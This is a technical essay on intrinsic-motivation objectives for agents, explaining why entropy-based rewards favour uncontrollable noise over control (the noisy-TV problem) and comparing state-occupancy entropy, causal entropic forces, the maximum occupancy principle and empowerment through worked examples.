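# Why entropy-maximising agents seek noise, and how to separate controllable from uncontrollable variety

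## Why an agent rewarded for variety may prefer noise

Entropy-maximising agents are idealised decision-makers rewarded for the variety of their possible futures, rather than for a set task such as winning a game or finding food. The reward is higher when more outcomes are possible and when their probabilities are more even. Researchers in artificial life, control theory and machine learning study such objectives as a way to produce behaviour without external reward, and some hope to use them to explain what makes something an agent.

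A future can be varied because the agent could bring about many different outcomes, or because the world is random and the outcome would be just as open if the agent did nothing. An objective that counts outcomes regardless of their origin rewards both kinds of variety equally, and randomness is often the easier one to find. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with three states. Under one such objective, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards the entropy of actions and of next states, every optimal policy picks a random state that carries no information and stays there.

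### States, actions and bits

An agent is usually modelled in steps. At each step the world is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action* a, and the world moves to a next state s'. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in every state. The *transition probability* p(s'|s,a) is a property of the world, and is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to s'. In a deterministic world all these transition probabilities are 0 or 1 (flipping the switch always turns on the light). Noise is the variation that the agent's actions do not determine and its model cannot predict. Capital letters S, A and S' stand for the state, action and next state as random variables.

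One way to measure how much can happen next is to count the possibilities. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early textbook on control and communication in animals and machines, W. Ross Ashby defined the *variety* of a set as the number of distinguishable elements in it. A row of twelve letters made up of a's, b's and c's has a variety of three. Ashby also used the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits, so a pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits and a set with only one kind of element has zero. Logarithms are convenient because bits add when the numbers of possibilities multiply. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick (3 bits) but not their sex, and his wife can distinguish their sex (1 bit) but not their breed. Together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes, or 4 bits.

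Ashby pointed out that variety depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each in any of eight positions, gives 64 signals up close but only 36 from too far away to tell which arm is which. Similarly, a screen of static shows a huge number of patterns to a camera that records every pixel, but just one to a viewer who registers only that the programme has gone off. A noise source therefore offers an agent variety only if the agent's sensors, or its designer's list of states, distinguish between the source's patterns.

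Counting has an obvious defect, which is that a one-in-a-million outcome adds as much as an even bet. *Entropy* repairs this. An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p, so 1 bit for an even chance and 2 bits for one chance in four. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(S') = −Σ p(s') log₂ p(s')

For N equally likely outcomes, the entropy is log₂ N bits, which is the same as Ashby's logarithmic variety. Uneven odds lower it. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

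Two more quantities complete the set, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, give the standard definitions. *Conditional entropy*, H(S'|A), is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known, averaged over actions:

H(S'|A) = −Σ p(a) Σ p(s'|a) log₂ p(s'|a)

*Mutual information*, I(A;S'), is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. It is symmetric, so knowing the next state reduces uncertainty about the action by the same amount.

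### Why anyone would reward variety

The slogan behind much of this work comes from the physicist and cybernetician Heinz von Foerster. *On Constructing a Reality* (von Foerster, 1973) ends with what he called the Ethical Imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He was writing about responsibility, not reward functions, but Salge, Glackin and Polani cite the maxim as a forerunner of *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses.

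In 2020 Hannes Hornischer and three co-authors went further and read the maxim as "future state maximization", an umbrella term for several such principles. Rovenskaya and Strelkovskii (2020), in *Control and Behavior*, agreed that the two seem similar but would not equate them. *The relationship of future state maximization and von Foerster's ethical imperative* (2020), a reply that draws on empowerment research, criticises both the umbrella term and the link to von Foerster.

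Von Foerster's wording supports the sceptics on noise, because his maxim refers to *choices* rather than outcomes. He repeated it in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), a talk to family therapists, just after telling them that the complement of necessity is choice, not chance. Rolling dice adds possible outcomes but no choices, so a purely random future would do nothing to satisfy the maxim, however high its entropy.

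There is also a practical argument that does not depend on von Foerster. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in sight, and without first simulating their lives with and without one. They suggest that people rely on a rule that is easy to apply, something like "be prepared", as a proxy for survival and reproduction. Evolution gives sparse feedback and cannot tune an organism for every situation, so a general signal that works in most situations would be useful. Money in the bank, rank in a group of chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium could then all count as the same good. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, say that such a signal should measure the options "available and visible to the organism".

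An agent rewarded for variety can behave in ways that look purposeful. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), a simulated agent follows an occupancy objective in a small world with food sources. The objective rewards entropy rather than eating, but a starved agent has no further options. When its energy falls to 15 units or below, the agent acts much less randomly and heads straight for food. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) built a controller that balances an inverted pendulum (a pole that topples unless something keeps correcting it) with no external reward for balancing.

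The food-seeking agent succeeds by maximising entropy, and the pendulum controller by maximising the mutual information between actions and later states. The difference is easy to miss because both could be described as "keeping the future open".

### Four rooms

Four small rooms are enough to show how the two quantities differ. Each room has four buttons, which the agent presses equally often, and the agent can tell all the resulting states apart.

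- In the *control room*, each button leads to its own state, every time.
- In the *noise room*, every button leads to one of the same 16 states at random, all equally likely.
- In the *mixed room*, each button has four states of its own and leads to one of those four at random, so there are 16 states in all.
- In the *dead-button room*, all four buttons lead to one and the same state.

Consider a single press, of button a, that leads to state s'. For an observer who did not see the button, the surprise is −log₂ p(s'). For an observer who did see it, the surprise is −log₂ p(s'|a). The first surprise equals the second plus the gap between them:

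−log₂ p(s') = log₂ [p(s'|a) / p(s')] − log₂ p(s'|a)

This holds for every possible press, so it also holds on average. Weight each combination of button and state by how often it occurs, and the left side becomes H(S'). The last term becomes H(S'|A). The middle term is the average amount that knowing the button takes off the surprise, which is the mutual information. Hence

H(S') = I(A;S') + H(S'|A)

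Total variety is *controllable variety*, I(A;S'), plus *uncontrollable variety*, H(S'|A). Nothing is left over.

The mixed room shows both parts at work. Each of its 16 states turns up one time in 16, so H(S') is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Once the observer knows the button, only four equally likely states remain, so H(S'|A) is 2 bits. The other 2 bits are control. The same arithmetic gives the rest:

| Room | Total variety, H(S') | Controllable, I(A;S') | Uncontrollable, H(S'\|A) |
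|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Noise room | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Mixed room | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead-button room | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The next state has 4 bits of entropy in the noise room and 2 bits in the control room. An agent rewarded only for that entropy would therefore choose the noise room over the control room, even though its buttons do nothing there. The mixed room also has 4 bits of entropy, so it would earn the same reward as the noise room, although the agent has 2 bits of control in the mixed room and none in the noise room.

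Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also check the controllable column by working back from the state to the button. Suppose someone enters the room after the press, sees the state, and tries to name the button. They always succeed in the control room and the mixed room, because no two buttons share a state. In the noise room and the dead-button room they can only guess, and will be right one time in four.

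This guessing game also shows why noise can offer so much more variety than control. Four buttons carry at most 2 bits, so a room with four buttons can't offer more than 2 bits of control per press, however elaborate its machinery. Noise isn't limited in this way. A die with a million faces supplies almost 20 bits, and adding faces would supply more without any extra effort from the agent.

The agent's actions also have no effect on the entropy that comes from noise. If the agent presses only the first button, the entropy of the next state falls from 2 bits to 0 in the control room and from 4 bits to 2 in the mixed room. In the noise room it stays at 4 bits, so the agent still receives the full reward.

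Ashby's concept of *constraint* fits the controllable part rather well. A constraint exists when fewer combinations occur than the separate parts would allow. Here, each combination is a button and the state that results from pressing it. In the control room, 4 buttons and 4 states would allow 16 combinations, but only 4 occur, a loss of 2 bits. In the mixed room, 16 of 64 combinations occur, also a loss of 2 bits. All 64 occur in the noise room and all 4 in the dead-button room, so neither shows any constraint. These losses match the controllable column exactly because the possible outcomes in each room are equally likely. Seen this way, control consists of *missing* variety, since button one never leads to the state that belongs to button two. An objective that only adds up variety does not measure what is missing.

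The problem disappears in a deterministic environment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward based on mutual information that maximises the entropy of the next state and minimises the entropy that remains once the action is known. In a deterministic environment the remaining entropy is zero, so total variety and controllable variety are equal. A demonstration in a deterministic maze is therefore no evidence about which of the two was responsible for the result.

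### Open futures without an agent

A preference for noise may be only a nuisance to engineer around if the goal is to make a robot wander about. It is a more serious problem for a theory of agency, because the theory is supposed to identify what distinguishes agents from other things.

Psychology offers one reason to think that entropy is the wrong thing to maximise. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in their 2014 paper, cite Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which says that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random outcomes, as in the noise room, or no outcomes, as in the dead-button room. The two rooms are equally bad for someone trying to get something done, and both have zero mutual information. But the noise room has the highest entropy in the table and the dead-button room has the lowest.

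A closely related problem in machine learning is called the *noisy-TV problem*. An agent rewarded for observations it failed to predict may stay in front of a television showing random static, because it can never learn to predict the next frame.

Entropy can be high even without an agent. A particle that hops left or right along a line with equal probability makes no choices, but after four hops it has followed one of 16 equally likely paths. Its *path entropy* (the entropy of whole trajectories) is therefore 4 bits, the same as for one press in the noise room. Many of those paths end in the same place, so its final position has less entropy, about 2.03 bits, but that is still slightly more than the next state in the control room. Tiomkin and colleagues explain that empowerment measures the diversity of states that an agent can actively generate, so it doesn't count the entropy of passive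 diffusion.

The proposal that agents act to reach high-entropy futures excludes a drifting particle, which has such a future but does not act. However, an agent that follows the proposal faithfully will enter a noise room if one is within reach. Entering is the only choice that matters, because once the agent is inside, its buttons give it no more control over where it ends up than the particle has.

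## Finding the part of an entropy objective that pays for noise

Some published objectives reward the entropy of all the states an agent visits, others reward the entropy of whole paths, and the maximum occupancy principle adds the entropy of actions to the entropy of their outcomes. Hardly any reward the entropy of the next state alone. The noise term, which was H(S'|A) in the four rooms, appears in a different place in each objective. We can find it by fixing the agent's actions and checking how much of the score remains.

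### Where the agent spends its time

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent could usefully learn without reward. They proposed that it learn to spread its time over states as evenly as the environment allows. They measured evenness by *state-occupancy entropy*, the entropy of the distribution of states the agent visits.

That distribution needs a definition, because early and late visits could count differently. Write d_t(s) for the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The discounted visit distribution averages these probabilities over time:

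d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ d_t(s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it. The factor 1 − γ in front makes the weights add up to one. There is a more concrete way to picture this. Suppose that before every move there is a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends. Then d(s) is the chance that the run ends in state s. With γ = 0.9, one run in ten ends before the agent has moved at all, and the average run lasts nine moves. The objective is the entropy of this distribution:

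H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

Hazan and colleagues maximise the entropy of d(s), the distribution of states the agent visits, in rounds. In each round they estimate d(s) and set the reward for each state to the slope of the entropy with respect to d(s), which is −log d(s) minus a constant, so rarely visited states get the highest reward. They then train a new policy on these rewards, add it to a pool, and repeat. The finished agent draws one policy from the pool at the start of each run and follows it until the end. As the pool grew, a simulated four-legged robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

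The reward −log d(s) depends only on how rare a state is. Each new pattern on a screen of static counts as a rare state, so the agent is rewarded for it even if it only watches.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* reduces the problem to a world with three states. The agent begins at START, and the other two are end states it cannot leave. It has two actions. TEST leads to the same end state in every run, and a hidden bit in the world's rules determines which one. RANDOM picks between the two end states with a fair coin toss.

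Let the discount factor be 0.9. Both actions leave a weight of 0.1 on START, since the agent is always there at step 0. TEST puts the other 0.9 on a single end state, and the entropy of a split into 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.469 bits. RANDOM puts 0.45 on each end state, which gives 1.369 bits. The agent may also mix the two, choosing TEST with probability p, and then

H(d) = h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2)

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The last term is largest for a fair coin, so any chance of choosing TEST lowers the score. At p = ½ it has already dropped to 1.199 bits. Every maximiser picks RANDOM with certainty, whatever the discount factor.

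We now fix the action. Under TEST, anyone who knows the step number and the hidden bit knows the state, so the 0.469 bits come entirely from not knowing the step number. RANDOM has the same 0.469 bits, plus 1 bit for the coin toss at every step from step 1 onwards. Those steps have a total weight of 0.9, so RANDOM's entropy is 0.9 bits higher than TEST's, and all of that difference is noise.

The extra entropy is also odd because it doesn't appear in any single run. An agent that picks RANDOM moves once and then stays put forever, like an agent that picks TEST. In either case, a single run visits only START and one end state, and those visits have an entropy of 0.469 bits. The extra entropy appears only when an observer pools many runs, half of which end in one state and half in the other.

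If the end states had exits and an agent moved between them at every step, each run would visit both repeatedly, yet H(d) would be 1.367 bits, slightly less than for the agent that tosses a coin once and stops. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help TEST either. START then has almost no weight, so TEST's score falls towards 0 while RANDOM's approaches 1 bit.

To an agent that considers both values of the hidden bit equally likely, TEST is at first as unpredictable as RANDOM, but the agent learns about its world only from TEST. State-occupancy entropy doesn't reward this learning, because it is calculated separately for each possible version of the world, and within any one version the result of TEST is fixed.

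Hazan and colleagues' learning algorithm restarts the agent many times to gather data from all over the state space. Over many restarts, a coin toss does yield data from both end states, so the example matters little if the objective is used to collect data. It matters more if the objective is used as an account of agency, because an agent that lives through one future reaches only one of the two end states.

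Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, argue that a discount factor gives an explorer an artificial horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. They drop the discount and maximise the entropy of the agent's long-run visits to state-action pairs. Older methods have to run the agent repeatedly to measure where it goes, but their method, EVE, computes this from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that combines the world's transition probabilities with a reference policy.

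They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. One long run then visits the states in the same proportions as many runs pooled together, so a single coin toss at the start doesn't raise the objective in the long run, but noise that the agent can draw on repeatedly still does. The noise room still scores higher than the control room, because pressing its buttons forever spreads the agent's visits evenly over 16 states instead of four.

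Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They describe their method as "not well-suited" to noisy-TV problems because its purpose is to maximise entropy, and suggest that those problems may need a more information-theoretic reward. Their experiments could not have exposed the weakness, because the current method covers only deterministic worlds and they tested it in grid worlds where the noise term is zero. They mention that the method can be extended to random dynamics with an extra loop of computation, and the problem would begin to appear in that version.

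### Counting paths: causal entropic forces

Path entropy takes into account the order in which the agent visits states, which state-occupancy entropy ignores. "Causal Entropic Forces", a 2013 physics letter by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, bases a theory of adaptive behaviour on path entropy. It proposes that a force pushes certain systems towards states from which more future paths are open, and that this may produce what we call intelligent behaviour.

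Take a system at a starting point x(0) and consider every path it could follow over the next τ seconds. Each path has some probability, given the start. The *causal path entropy* S_c is the entropy of that distribution over paths, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant to put it in physical units. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): "Causal Entropic Forces"*, wrote mainly to point out that he had published similar relations a decade earlier, but he sets out the letter's formulas side by side with his own. The force along coordinate q_j is

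F_j(X₀, τ) = T_c ∂S_c(X, τ)/∂q_j(0), evaluated at X = X₀

Here T_c is a constant that sets the strength of the force. The force pushes the system in a given direction in proportion to how much a small shift of the starting point in that direction raises the path entropy.

A corridor of five squares illustrates the force. A walker hops one square left or right with equal probability, except that at either end it can only hop back. Over two hops, a walker starting in the middle square has four equally likely paths, or 2 bits of path entropy. One square off-centre, the first hop adds 1 bit, but half the time it ends at a wall, where the next hop is forced, so the total is 1.5 bits. From an end square, the total is 1 bit. Path entropy rises by half a bit per square towards the middle, so the force points there. Without walls, every square would have a path entropy of 2 bits and there would be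 no force, which is the core of an objection Kappen raised in *Comment* (2013).

Canessa also gives a second form of the force, which is more revealing about noise. The calculation starts from how a path's probability changes when the starting point shifts, and that change turns out to be proportional to the random kick f_j(0) that the system receives at the outset. Up to a positive constant, the force is then

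F_j ∝ average over paths of f_j(0) × (−ln Pr(path))

One could compute it by simulating many paths driven by random kicks, weighting the first kick of each path by how surprising the whole path was, and averaging the results. The system then moves in the direction of the kicks that began the rarer paths.

This formula has no term for the agent's actions, so fixing what the agent does leaves the entire path entropy unchanged. One can defend the formula by treating the random kicks as stand-ins for moves the system might make, which is reasonable for a cart whose own motor could supply every kick. The defence fails for a sailing boat in gusty weather, because the boat can follow many of the possible paths only if the wind happens to blow it along them.

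*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the theory to groups of animals, reports that the force made a diverse range of systems behave in apparently intelligent ways, such as mimicking animal tool use. These demonstrations, in systems that the proposers chose, establish that a simple rule about paths can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. They don't show that the number of options caused that behaviour, because the same random motion represented both what the system could do and what could happen to it.

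The same work puts the theory in a convenient form for decisions. A causal-entropic system assigns the same probability to every available future path, much as a gas in equilibrium is equally likely to be in any of its microstates. If the left branch of a fork in a road leads to one village and the right branch splits three ways to three more, the four equally likely paths have an entropy of 2 bits, and the traveller should go right three times in four.

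Suppose now that when the traveller goes right, a bus driver picks one of the three villages by rolling a die. If the traveller goes right with probability p, the path entropy in bits is h(p) + p log₂ 3, which reaches its maximum of 2 bits at p = ¾. The best p and the maximum entropy are the same as before, even though the traveller now decides only between left and right. Once that decision is known, 1.189 of the 2 bits remain, all from the die. When the traveller could also choose the village, knowing the traveller's choices left no entropy.

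### Adding actions to outcomes: the maximum occupancy principle

The maximum occupancy principle treats actions and outcomes separately, unlike the entropic force, so its noise term is easy to identify. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues proposed it in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024) as a theory of what animals and other agents do when they have no task. They object that agents driven by causal entropy or empowerment hover near unstable states, such as a pole balanced upright, and show little variety once there. In their view, the goal of behaviour is to keep moving through as many different sequences of actions and states as possible.

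The agent's return along a path is

R = −Σ γᵗ ln [π(a_t|s_t)^α · p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)^β]

with a weight α > 0 for actions and β ≥ 0 for outcomes. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of surprises, so the agent earns α times the surprise of its own action plus β times the surprise of what the world does next. Averaged over everything that might happen from state s, this becomes

V(s) = expected value of Σ γᵗ [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S'|s_t, a_t)]

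H(A|s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice in the state it has reached. H(S'|s_t, a_t) is the noise term, which here has its own weight, β. The noise term is deliberate. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues introduce the principle with a drawing of an agent standing between two rooms that offer the same number of actions, and they explain that the agent prefers the room with more random transitions.

The best an agent can do from each state satisfies

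V*(s) = α ln Σ_a exp{[β H(S'|s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V*(s')] / α}

and the optimal policy picks each action with probability proportional to its own exponential term in that sum. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution, that the solution is the maximum over all policies, and that repeated substitution converges to it from any positive starting values. The policy stays random even at the optimum, because varied action earns reward. A state that traps the agent with a single action and a single outcome is worth nothing, so the agent avoids death without a separate instruction to do so.

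Because of the exponential, when α = β = 1, each bit of randomness in an action's outcome doubles the odds that the agent will choose it, if the options are otherwise equal. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* illustrates this with a five-state example. One action, TEST, reveals a hidden bit with certainty. Another leads to one of two uninformative states by a fair draw. Nothing more can happen after either action. The odds are two to one in favour of the draw, so an optimal agent chooses TEST one time in three. This preference for noise is weaker than under state-occupancy entropy, whose maximisers never choose TEST.

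The four rooms can now have occupancy scores. Count a single press with α = β = 1, and keep the units in bits (the formulas above use natural logarithms, in which one bit is about 0.69). The agent presses four buttons equally often, so the action entropy is 2 bits in every room. Adding the uncontrollable variety of 0, 4, 2 and 0 bits gives scores of 2, 6, 4 and 2. Part of the action entropy may leave no trace in the outcome. This part is H(A|S'), the uncertainty about the button that remains after seeing the state, and separating it out shows what each score consists of:

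| Room | Control, I(A;S') | Choice without effect, H(A\|S') | Noise, H(S'\|A) | Occupancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Noise room | 0 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| Mixed room | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Dead-button room | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The entropy of the next state was 4 bits in both the noise room and the mixed room, but the occupancy score is higher in the noise room, where the buttons do nothing. The score is the same in the control room and the dead-button room, because it counts button presses as variety whether or not they have any effect. It therefore rewards ineffective actions as well as noise. Even with the noise term removed, an agent would earn 2 bits for pressing four dead buttons at random.

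Suppose the agent starts in a hallway with one door to each room, and the episode ends after one button press inside a room. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy enters the noise room 69% of the time, the mixed room 20% of the time, and the control room and the dead-button room about 6% of the time each.

### Why rarity counts whoever caused it

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do not simply assert that entropy is the right measure. They derive it from conditions that any measure of occupancy ought to meet. A step of a path consists of an action and the state that follows, and the probability of that step is the product p = π(a|s) p(s'|s,a). Let C(p) be the gain in occupancy from taking the step. They require the following:

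- The gain depends only on the probability p.
- Rarer steps bring a larger gain, so C falls as p rises.
- C is smooth, in the sense that its slope changes continuously.
- Gains are additive, so the expected gain from a two-step path equals the expected gain from the first step plus the expected gain from the second.

Only functions of the form C(p) = −k ln p, with k positive, satisfy all four conditions, and the average of this gain is the entropy.

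The proof is short. Consider first a world where the same step happens with certainty every time. Additivity gives C(1) = C(1) + C(1), so C(1) = 0, and a step that was bound to happen earns nothing. Next, consider a world that moves to a junction with probability t and otherwise stops for good. From the junction it goes to one of n places with equal probability. A path to any one of those places has probability t/n, and after the common terms cancel, additivity requires

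C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n)

With t = ½ and n = 4, for example, a path of probability ⅛ must be worth as much as a one-in-two step and a one-in-four step together. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and multiplying by t gives

(t/n) C'(t/n) = t C'(t)

The quantity x C'(x) therefore has the same value at t as at t/n, for every whole number n. Repeatedly multiplying and dividing by whole numbers can bring t as close as we like to any number between 0 and 1. Since C is smooth, x C'(x) must then be a constant, which we call −k. Integrating gives C(x) = −k ln x, where the constant of integration is zero because C(1) = 0, and k is positive because rarer steps gain more.

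The mathematics is sound, but none of the conditions depends on who or what made a step rare. An agent that picks one of eight buttons with equal probability, each with a certain result, takes a step of probability ⅛. So does an agent with a single button that sets off an eight-way lottery. Because the gain must depend only on p, both steps must have the same gain, even without assuming additivity or smoothness. This requirement also rules out mutual information, which compares p(s'|a) with p(s'), because calculating p(s') also requires the probability of reaching the state with the other buttons.

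Someone who cares about control could reasonably reject that requirement. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues would defend it by pointing to additivity. They criticise empowerment because the information between a path of actions and a path of states is not the sum of the information at each step. An additive measure is easier to compute with, but that may not be a reason to think agents maximise it.

The derivation also covers only equal weights, because it applies to the product of the action's probability and the outcome's probability. Once α and β differ, the gain no longer depends on p alone, and the uniqueness result doesn't cover it. The four conditions therefore lead only to the version of the principle that rewards noise at the same rate as choice. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues introduce the weights as a generalisation. They tried positive values of β in worlds with a noisy region, but set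 β to zero in several of their best-known simulations, including a food-seeking agent in a grid world and the main runs of a walking quadruped. The runs with β at zero show what varied action can achieve, but they are no evidence for rewarding random outcomes.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do offer a case where rewarding random outcomes looks attractive. An agent shares an arena with a pet that moves at random, and the pet's position is part of the state. By pressing a lever in one corner, the agent can open or close a fence that confines the pet but not the agent. When β is 0, the agent gains nothing from the pet's movement, and the fence is open about half the time. When β is 1, the agent leaves the fence open almost all the time, giving up some variety in its own actions so that the pet can roam. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the formula contains nothing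 about the pet except its transition probabilities, so the agent would keep the fence open just as often for a ball that a fan blew about in the same random pattern.

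## Deciding whether noise changes what the agent does

An objective can reward noise without making the agent seek it. If every policy gets the same 4 bits from a noise source, those bits raise all the scores equally and the best policy stays the same. Noise changes behaviour only when its amount depends on what the agent does, so we need to know how that amount varies between policies as well as where the noise enters the formula.

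### Worlds without noise

In a deterministic world all variety is controllable, so the agent maximises both entropy and mutual information by reaching every state it can equally often. If it can reach N states, both have a maximum of log₂ N bits. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can achieve, so it is also log₂ N bits.

Two actions may lead to the same state. An agent with five buttons and four reachable states gets only 1.92 bits if it presses all five equally often, because one state turns up twice as often as the others. It gets the full 2 bits by treating the two duplicate buttons as one.

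The same count works for several moves at once. Suppose a robot on a floor of square tiles can move one tile in any of four directions or stay put. After two moves, it can end on any of 13 tiles if it starts in the middle of the floor (3.70 bits), but only 6 if it starts in a corner (2.58 bits). It will therefore leave the corner whether it maximises entropy or empowerment. This equivalence applies to the robot's final position. The entropy of its path can be higher, up to 4.64 bits, because its 25 possible pairs of moves trace 25 different paths across the open floor.

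### Noise that runs alongside the agent's world

Suppose now that every room has a television showing one of 16 patterns, drawn afresh at each step with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The full state has a part X that the agent controls and an *exogenous* part E that it does not. Because the two are independent, their entropies add:

H(X', E') = H(X') + H(E')

The television raises the control room's entropy from 2 bits to 6 and the dead-button room's from 0 to 4. The control room is still ahead by 2 bits, so the agent still prefers it. Using the patterns to decide which button to press would not help, because whatever patterns have appeared, the controlled part can have no more entropy than it could without a television.

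For noise to leave the best policy unchanged, the television must be on in every room and the agent must be unable to look away. For state-occupancy entropy, the exogenous process must also have the same distribution at every step. Suppose a lamp is on at even steps and off at odd steps, and an agent divides its time equally between two rooms. If the agent changes rooms at every step, it always sees the lamp on in one room and off in the other, which gives two combinations and 1 bit of entropy. If it stays in each room for two steps at a time, it sees all four combinations and gets 2 bits. The lamp therefore changes the best policy, although it isn't random and the agent cannot affect it.

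A constant reward per step can also change what the agent does if the agent can affect the number of steps. When a run ends at the agent's death, a television that gives 4 bits per step adds 4 bits to a life of one step and 20 bits to a life of five. The agent therefore has a reason to stay alive even if its buttons do nothing. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) discusses the idea that occupying future paths amounts to remaining alive.

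### Noise that depends on place or action

Noise often varies from place to place. If the wind adds a Gaussian displacement with variance σ² at every step, the entropy of that displacement is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which is 2.05 bits for a variance of 1 and 3.05 bits for a variance of 4. A different unit of length would change both numbers but not the difference, so the region with variance 4 always has one more bit of noise per step. Under the maximum occupancy principle with equal weights, doubling the typical size of the gusts is worth as much to the agent as doubling its number of equally likely actions.

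If an objective rewards only the entropy of the next state, the agent gains less than this extra bit, because the wind also blurs the effects of its actions. Suppose those effects have a Gaussian spread with variance 3. In the calm region, the total variance is 4 and the agent has 1 bit of control. In the rough region, the total variance is 7 and control falls to 0.40 bits. The noise term rises by 1 bit and control falls by about 0.60, so the agent gains 0.40 bits of entropy by moving to the rough region, where it has less control.

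Noise can also depend on the action. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle favours actions with random results, but *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an earlier version of the maximum occupancy paper, shows that the agent's choice also depends on which actions become available afterwards. The agent chooses an action with a predictable result more often if that action opens up many more actions than a random one does, and almost never if it leads only to a dead end.

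Rewarding an agent for triggering noise also penalises it for stopping noise. Suppose one button blanks the 16-pattern television for a single step, another does nothing, and what happens afterwards is the same either way. With equal weights, the agent is 16 times as likely to press the button that does nothing, so it presses the blanking button one time in 17.

### Kappen's objection to causal entropic forces

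The causal entropic force pushes a system towards starting points with higher path entropy. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) simulated this force in several mechanical systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there. The randomness came from Gaussian kicks whose strength was the same everywhere. Hilbert Kappen argued in *Comment* that such kicks should produce no force.

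Kappen considers a system that moves in small steps:

x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t) + random kick

The function f can be anything, so it can include gravity, springs and the tipping of a pole. The kick is Gaussian with variance ν(x_t). The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its surprise is a sum, and the average surprise is a sum of averages. In one dimension, with T steps,

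S(x₀) = Σ average of s(x_t), for t = 0 to T − 1, where s(x) = ½ log₂[2πe ν(x)]

In more dimensions, the determinant of the noise covariance replaces ν, and the constant changes. The function f moves the centre of the distribution at each step but does not widen it, so s does not depend on f. If ν is the same everywhere, each step adds s, and path entropy is T × s from any starting point. Its slope is therefore zero, and so is the force.

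The paths are exactly as varied as the kicks, because anyone who knows the rule and the starting point can work out either one from the other. The kicks are equally varied everywhere, so the paths from an upright pole are no more varied than those from a hanging pole, even though an upright pole can fall either way and a hanging pole just swings a little.

A system's dynamics can change the entropy of its final position without changing the entropy of its path. Consider two systems that receive a random kick at each step. One first doubles its distance from zero (x' = 2x + kick), and the other halves it (x' = x/2 + kick). With Gaussian kicks of variance 1, the position after two steps has a variance of 5 in the unstable system and 1.25 in the stable one. The final position therefore has exactly 1 bit more entropy in the unstable system, even though the entropy of the two-step path is 4.09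 bits in both.

Kappen's formula also implies that when the noise is uneven, path entropy can vary, but only because some starting points lead to stronger kicks than others. The force therefore points towards noise. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), which comes from work on a rival account of how living things behave, similarly concludes that the amplitude of random fluctuations determines the entropy of paths.

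Wissner-Gross and Freer recognised that their force vanishes in three limits: when the dynamics are the same everywhere, when the time horizon shrinks to zero, and when the system and its surroundings are deterministic. In a deterministic control room, empowerment is 2 bits but causal path entropy is zero, because the formula for the force contains no actions.

### Where Kappen's argument does not apply

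Kappen allows for some exceptions, such as a wall that absorbs whatever hits it. In the corridor of five squares, a walker who hops past either end would then disappear. If we add up the entropy contributions of only the surviving two-hop paths, each square has the same score as it did when the end squares forced the walker back, so there is again a force toward the middle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation assigns zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, which resembles absorption. Kappen responds that the collisions in all their examples are elastic. A path that bounces off a wall is the mirror image of one that would have gone through it, so both contribute equally to the entropy.

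That response depends on recording momentum as well as position. A particle that bounces generally has a different momentum from one that reached the same spot directly, so the two paths remain distinct. If we recorded only positions, some paths would merge. For a particle that starts right at the wall, the two halves of the bell curve would fold onto each other, which would reduce the entropy by exactly 1 bit and create a force away from the wall. Wissner-Gross and Freer define their paths by both position and momentum, so they can't get the force from this merging.

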